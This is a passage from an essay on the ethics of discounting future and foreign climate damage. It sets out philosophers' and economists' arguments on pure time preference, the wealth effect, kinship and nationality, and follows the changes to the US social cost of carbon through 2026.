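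Most of the gap between the two men's discount rates comes from the wealth effect, ηg, rather than from δ. If Nordhaus had used Stern's δ, his rate would still have been 4.1 percent, and the million dollars of damage would have counted for about $18,000. With growth of 2 percent a year, the average person in a century will be about seven times as rich as today, and with an η of 2, an extra dollar will do only about one fifty-second as much good. Someone who cares equally about people now and people in a century can therefore give the later dollar much less weight.

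We can't observe how much a later person's wellbeing ought to count, so δ is an ethical choice. Stern sets it at 0.1 percent to allow for the chance each year that humanity dies out. Growth is a forecast, and η is partly empirical and partly ethical, because it depends on what money does for people and on how much inequality matters.

The wealth effect justifies a lower weight only if the victims will be richer than the people who pay. Suppose a family in Pakistan spends $4,000 a year and an Ohio household spends $80,000. After 50 years of 2 percent growth, the Pakistani family will spend about $10,800, less than a seventh of what the Ohio household spends now. With an η of 1, a dollar of flood damage would hurt that family more than seven times as much as giving up a dollar now would hurt the Ohio household. The Ramsey rule doesn't account for such cases because it uses average consumption.

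### The case against pure time preference

Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on weak imagination. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick had already argued that the date at which people live cannot affect the value of their happiness. In 1984, Derek Parfit wrote that nobody thinks we may care less about the effects of our actions by some percentage for every yard between us and the victims, and he saw no better reason to do so for every year.

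In *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, Mogensen quotes a similar argument by the political philosopher Simon Caney. Caney argues that being born later does not make people less deserving or their needs less pressing, so it is not the kind of fact that can reduce what others owe them.

John Broome, an economist turned philosopher, raises a problem of consistency. Suppose the weight of a death falls by 1.5 percent a year. If the rule covers the past as well as the future, a death in 1926 was more than four times as bad as one in 2026, which is absurd. If it covers only the future, people's judgements will change over time. In 2026 they will count a death in 2100 as a third as bad as one in 2026, but in 2100 they will count the two as equally bad.

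The economist Tyler Cowen added a simpler case, in which a woman could live either in this century or the next. She would be slightly better off in the next, and nobody else would be affected, yet a positive δ can rank the later life lower.

Parfit accepted that we may have reason to give distant harms less weight because later people may be richer or efforts to help them may fail. He thought we should state those reasons openly, since they do not grow at a steady rate each year.

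### Kinship, sacrifice and market returns

According to the philosopher Toby Ord, philosophers almost unanimously reject pure time preference. Lloyd (2021) cites Ord in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations* before defending pure time preference.

Mogensen begins his defence of giving distant harms less weight by noting that he cares more about his wife than about other people, but does not think they have a lower moral status. He argues that people may likewise care more about their children than their grandchildren, and more about their grandchildren than later descendants. Parfit had already objected that family ties do not excuse inflicting grave harm. Mogensen disagrees, arguing that someone who may divert a runaway trolley from five people onto one would have much stronger reasons not to if the one were her own child. But she has to choose between victims, so the case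 does not show that she may endanger strangers for her own convenience.

The kinship argument also doesn't apply to many of the people climate change will harm. An Ohioan's ties to her own descendants weaken with each generation, but a stranger in Pakistan born in 2100 is no more distantly related to her than one born in 2020. Mogensen recognises this limit and replies that climate change is a decision for humanity as a whole, and that everyone alive today, taken together, is more closely related to the next generation than to later ones. That might justify discounting in a global treaty, but it does much less to justify one household's refusal to help a foreign town.

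Lloyd defends the stronger view that nearness in time itself strengthens the duty to rescue people. In his thought experiment, a woman who can never leave a military bunker can disarm only one of two missiles. One will kill 5,000 people in five days, and the other will kill 6,000 in 70 years. Many people he has asked would disarm the first.

A δ of about 0.26 percent a year is enough for that choice, because it makes 6,000 deaths in 70 years count for less than 5,000 now. With Nordhaus's 1.5 percent, the woman should save the 5,000 even if the later missile would kill 14,000. Lloyd himself thinks the weight of later lives has to level off somewhere above zero, but under exponential discounting it keeps shrinking towards zero.

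Lloyd also argues that ordinary people may share his view. In Frederick's 2003 survey, 64 percent said a death from pollution next year and one in 100 years were equally bad. Yet the median respondent thought a programme would have to save 324 people a century from now to match one that saved 100 this year, which implies an annual discount rate of about 1.2 percent. Lloyd considers these answers consistent because two deaths can be equally bad while people have a stronger duty to prevent the nearer one. Doubts about the later programme would also explain the answers.

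Kenneth Arrow, a Nobel-winning economist, objected that a δ of zero would require too much sacrifice from people alive today. In the simplest version of Ramsey's model, with a constant return on investment, people should save a share of their income equal to 1/η when δ is zero. If η is 1.5, they should save two-thirds, mostly for the benefit of people who will be richer than they are. If η is 3, they should save only a third, so the excessive sacrifice may come from a low η rather than from a δ of zero. A limit on sacrifice also applies to helping anyone, whenever they live, so it lets the Ohio household give more weight to its own costs (*k*) but not less to distant harm (*w*).

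Nordhaus based his discount rate mainly on market returns. If investments earn 5.5 percent a year, $4,700 will grow to about $1 million in a century. Spending more than that today to prevent $1 million of damage a century from now would leave people then poorer than investing the money would. This is a good argument for choosing the investment with the higher return, provided that someone makes that investment and the proceeds reach the people who suffer the damage. A household that spends $20 on dinner instead of on preventing climate damage has not invested the money for them. People who are not yet born also cannot take part in the market.

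### What economists and philosophers recommend

In 2014 Drupp and colleagues surveyed economists who had published on discounting, and 197 responded. The median recommended discount rate for long-term public projects was 2 percent, and more than three-quarters found that figure acceptable, though recommendations ranged from 0 to 10 percent.

They were much more divided over δ. Zero was the most common answer, and 38 percent chose 0.1 percent or less, but the median was 0.5 percent and the mean 1.1 percent. The researchers estimated that an economist who relied only on market returns would recommend a rate 2 percentage points higher than one who relied only on justice to later generations. Most economists gave some weight to both.

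In *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* (2023), Nesje, Drupp and colleagues put the same questions to philosophers. Of the 46 they identified as experts, 29 replied and 11 recommended a discount rate. The average was 2.27 percent, the same as the economists' average.

This agreement is partly a coincidence. The philosophers' median δ was much lower (0.075 percent against 0.5), but their median η was higher (1.25 against 1). With growth of 1.7 percent, the economists' average forecast, the sums are:

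- philosophers: 0.075 + 1.25 × 1.7 = 2.2 percent;
- economists: 0.5 + 1 × 1.7 = 2.2 percent.

The philosophers were less willing to favour the present for its own sake, but they cared more about inequality and so gave less weight to damage to richer people. In a standard climate model, both sets of values lead to a recommended warming limit of about 1.4°C by 2100.

Eleven people are a small sample, and nearly half of the philosophers who replied gave no numbers, so the averages probably leave out those who most distrust the Ramsey rule. One philosopher recommended an η of 1.5 in general but 0 for wrongful harm to later generations, including climate change, which implies that a victim's wealth does not excuse the harm.

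### Does it matter where a stranger lives?

In a 1972 essay, the philosopher Peter Singer argued that if we can prevent something very bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to. He used this principle to explain why almost everyone thinks they should wade into a shallow pond to save a drowning child, even if it muddies their clothes. The principle takes no account of distance, so a starving child ten thousand miles away has the same claim to help as a neighbour's child. Singer was writing about refugees from East Bengal, now Bangladesh, whom rich countries were doing little to help.

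Many critics think the principle is too demanding, since it seems to require people to keep giving until they are nearly poor. But someone can reject those demands and still accept the point about distance. For example, a family that gives only 20 dollars a year can still ask where the money will do the most good.

Governments favour people based more on citizenship than on distance. Honolulu is more than ten times as far from Columbus, Ohio, as Toronto is, yet Ohioans' federal taxes fund disaster relief in Hawaii and not in Ontario. Defenders of this arrangement have to explain why nationality matters.

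The political theorist David Miller argues that members of a nation owe one another more than they owe outsiders, much as relatives do, because they share an identity and a history. Robert Goodin gives a more practical reason for putting compatriots first. A hospital assigns each patient to a particular doctor because patients do better that way, although every patient matters equally. States similarly divide up the work of looking after people. But when a patient's doctor cannot cope, other doctors have to step in. The same applies to states, and Pakistan could hardly cope alone with 40 billion dollars of flood damage.

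Either argument could justify the Ohio household in choosing a flood wall at home over an equally useful one in Pakistan, but not in ignoring Pakistan. Miller holds that people must respect foreigners' basic rights. Most people show a mild preference for compatriots when they divide money, and that preference fits his view better than a government policy that gives foreigners no weight.

### Causing harm and failing to help

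Singer and Miller disagree about whom people should help, but emissions injure people in other countries. Even those who deny any duty to send aid abroad usually accept a duty not to injure foreigners. For example, a factory owner in Detroit who poisons the water in Windsor, Ontario, cannot defend himself by saying that he owes more to Americans.

Several philosophers base their case for climate action on the duty not to harm others. Henry Shue argues that the countries that grew rich by burning fossil fuels left others to bear part of the damage without their consent, and should therefore pay most to put it right. Caney argues that climate change threatens people's rights to life, health and subsistence, and that these rights limit what others may do for profit. Broome considers most emissions by people in rich countries unjust because the harm is serious, and the emitters cause it for their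 own benefit, rarely compensate anyone and could easily avoid it.

The debt can be estimated roughly. Fabre's figures for a global carbon price imply that the average American causes about 16 tonnes of emissions a year. At $190 a tonne, a US government estimate from 2023, that is about $3,000 of damage. If roughly 30 percent of it falls in the United States, as Burke and colleagues estimate, the other $2,100 falls abroad, which is $175 a month. The charity asked the Ohio household for much less, $20 a month.

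Mogensen points out that the non-identity problem complicates claims about harm to people in the far future. Climate policies affect who meets whom and when they have children, so few of the people alive in 2300 would have existed under a different policy. On some theories, emissions cannot harm those people, because they are not worse off than they would otherwise have been. Mogensen accepts that their suffering still matters. The problem does not arise for people already alive, including children who will live to see 2100.

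### Does one drive harm anyone?

In 2005 the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong asked whether it is wrong to drive a gas-guzzling car on a sunny Sunday just for fun. He could find no convincing principle that forbids it. He argues that climate change will happen whether or not he takes the drive, and that the drive alone would not cause it. He compares it to pouring a quart of water into a river that is already going to flood a town downstream. He thinks citizens' main duty is to press their governments to act, as Gardiner also argues.

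His critics reply that a small chance of a large harm still counts. Suppose that every 1,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide destroys one house worth $190,000, and smaller amounts do nothing. A drive that emits 30 kilograms then has about a 1 in 33,000 chance of destroying a house, so its expected damage is $5.70. The argument also works if damage doesn't come in regular steps. If people cancelled every drive in the world one by one, all the damage from driving would eventually disappear, so the average drive must cause the total damage divided by the number of drives.

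In a 2018 article, Ewan Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong denied that a single car trip triggers anything, because dangerous warming emerges only from enormous quantities of greenhouse gas. Broome answered that the atmosphere is so unstable that any emission changes later weather, preventing some disasters and causing others, but that on average the added warmth does harm.

Estimates of the harm from one person's emissions vary greatly. The philosopher John Nolt calculated that an average American's lifetime emissions cause the serious suffering or death of one or two people, while Broome estimated that someone in a rich country causes the loss of about six months of healthy life.

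The critics' arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it supports only a modest conclusion about any one drive. Someone who breaks a neighbour's $5.70 flowerpot for fun has not done anything terrible, but she ought to replace it. Broome therefore recommends that people offset their emissions, which works only if the offsets actually remove or prevent the same amount of gas. Sinnott-Armstrong may still be right that a person can achieve more through politics than by giving up Sunday drives.

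### What the United States counts

The social cost of carbon is an estimate, in dollars, of the damage done by one more tonne of carbon dioxide. US agencies used it to judge whether the benefits of a rule, such as a limit on car exhaust, outweighed the costs. The official figure depended heavily on the discount rate and on whose damage officials counted. All the figures in the table are for emissions in 2020, but they are in dollars of different years.

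| Administration | Discount rate | Whose damage | Dollars per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama | 3 percent | The world's | 42 |
| Trump, first term | 3 percent | The United States' | about 7 |
| Trump, first term | 7 percent | The United States' | about 1 |
| Biden, 2021 | 3 percent | The world's | 51 |
| Biden, 2023 | 2 percent at first, then falling | The world's | 190 |
| Trump, second term | None | Nobody's | No figure |

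The Obama administration's working group also reported results at discount rates of 2.5 and 5 percent, according to *The Role of Uncertainty in Controlling Climate Change* (2020). During Trump's first term, officials cut the social cost of carbon from $42 to about $1 a tonne without finding that a tonne does less damage. Leaving out damage in other countries divided the figure by about six, and raising the discount rate from 3 to 7 percent divided it by about seven again.

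The 7 percent rate came from federal guidance on the average return on private capital, so it depends on the market argument. That argument assumes that someone invests the money for the victims, which no agency had arranged to do. The rate was also twice the highest rate that the median economist in Drupp and colleagues' survey would accept, which was 3.5 percent.

Supporters of counting only American damage argue that a government should serve its own citizens. That would be a reasonable way to choose between flood walls in Ohio and Pakistan, but here Americans cause the damage, and counting only their own losses gives foreign victims a weight of zero. The policy is bad for Americans too if it encourages other countries to free-ride.

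The Biden administration's $51 was essentially Obama's $42 adjusted for inflation. The later rise to $190 came from a lower discount rate and newer estimates of the damage. Lowering the discount rate from 3 to 2 percent raised New York State's figure from $40 to $125, according to Nesje and colleagues. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimate ranged from $120 at 2.5 percent to $340 at 1.5 percent.

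Early in his second term, Trump ordered EPA to consider dropping the social cost of carbon, and EPA announced that it was revisiting the figure. In May 2025 the White House told agencies in a memo to stop putting a dollar value on climate damage unless a law "plainly required" it. Chemnick (2025), in *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*, reported that Jeffrey Clark, who wrote the memo, expected such cases to be "zero to none". In June 2025, EPA proposed to scrap carbon limits for power plants without estimating the cost of the extra warming.

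In 2026 the federal government still had no official figure for the social cost of carbon, and it had weakened the legal basis for the rules that used one. In February, Trump revoked the endangerment finding, the 2009 conclusion that greenhouse gases threaten human health, which had required the government to regulate them. Tandon, Keating and colleagues (2026), in *What does Trump’s repeal of US ‘endangerment finding’ mean for climate action?*, expected several legal challenges. In September, EPA was about to formally rescind the carbon limits on power plants, according to Carbon Brief's *Trump ‘to rescind’ more carbon rules* (2026). Some states still use the social cost of carbon. *What exactly is the "social cost" of carbon emissions?* (Pope, 2026) reported that Virginia's governor included language about it in a new energy plan in October.

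The administration objects that the social cost of carbon is too uncertain, logically flawed and short of empirical support, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Social Cost of Carbon Is Gone*. The uncertainty is real, but leaving the damage out of a cost-benefit comparison has the same effect as setting it at zero, which no serious estimate supports. Uncertainty is often a reason to give the future more weight, and the economists who mentioned it in Drupp and colleagues' survey recommended discount rates about 0.7 percentage points lower than the others did. Setting the damage at zero also goes further than favouring compatriots, because it leaves out extra deaths in Phoenix as well as in Faisalabad.

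### Which lower weights can people defend?

The Ohio household refused to pay 20 dollars to prevent 60 dollars of damage. If it trusts the scheme and values a stranger's dollar as much as its own, it can justify refusing only with a *w* below one-third. A moderate preference for compatriots, with a *w* of 0.7, would not justify refusing, because the damage would still count for 42 dollars.

Suppose the flood were also 50 years away. The result would then depend on δ:

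| δ | Source | Weight of the damage, with *w* at 0.7 for nationality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.075 percent | Median philosopher | $40 |
| 0.5 percent | Median economist | $33 |
| 1.5 percent | Nordhaus | Just under $20 |

The household could therefore barely justify refusing, and only by combining a preference for compatriots with a δ that most of the surveyed experts would consider too high. If the victims were still poorer than the household in 50 years, the wealth effect would count against refusing.

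A dollar of damage matters less to people who will be richer, which is a good reason to give it less weight. A moderate preference for one's own family or country is also reasonable when deciding whom to help. A small δ has a few serious defenders, but a δ of several percent a year has almost none, and neither does discounting by distance in miles. Nationality is a poor excuse for harm that one has caused, so the household's strongest defence would cover only the part of the payment that is a gift.
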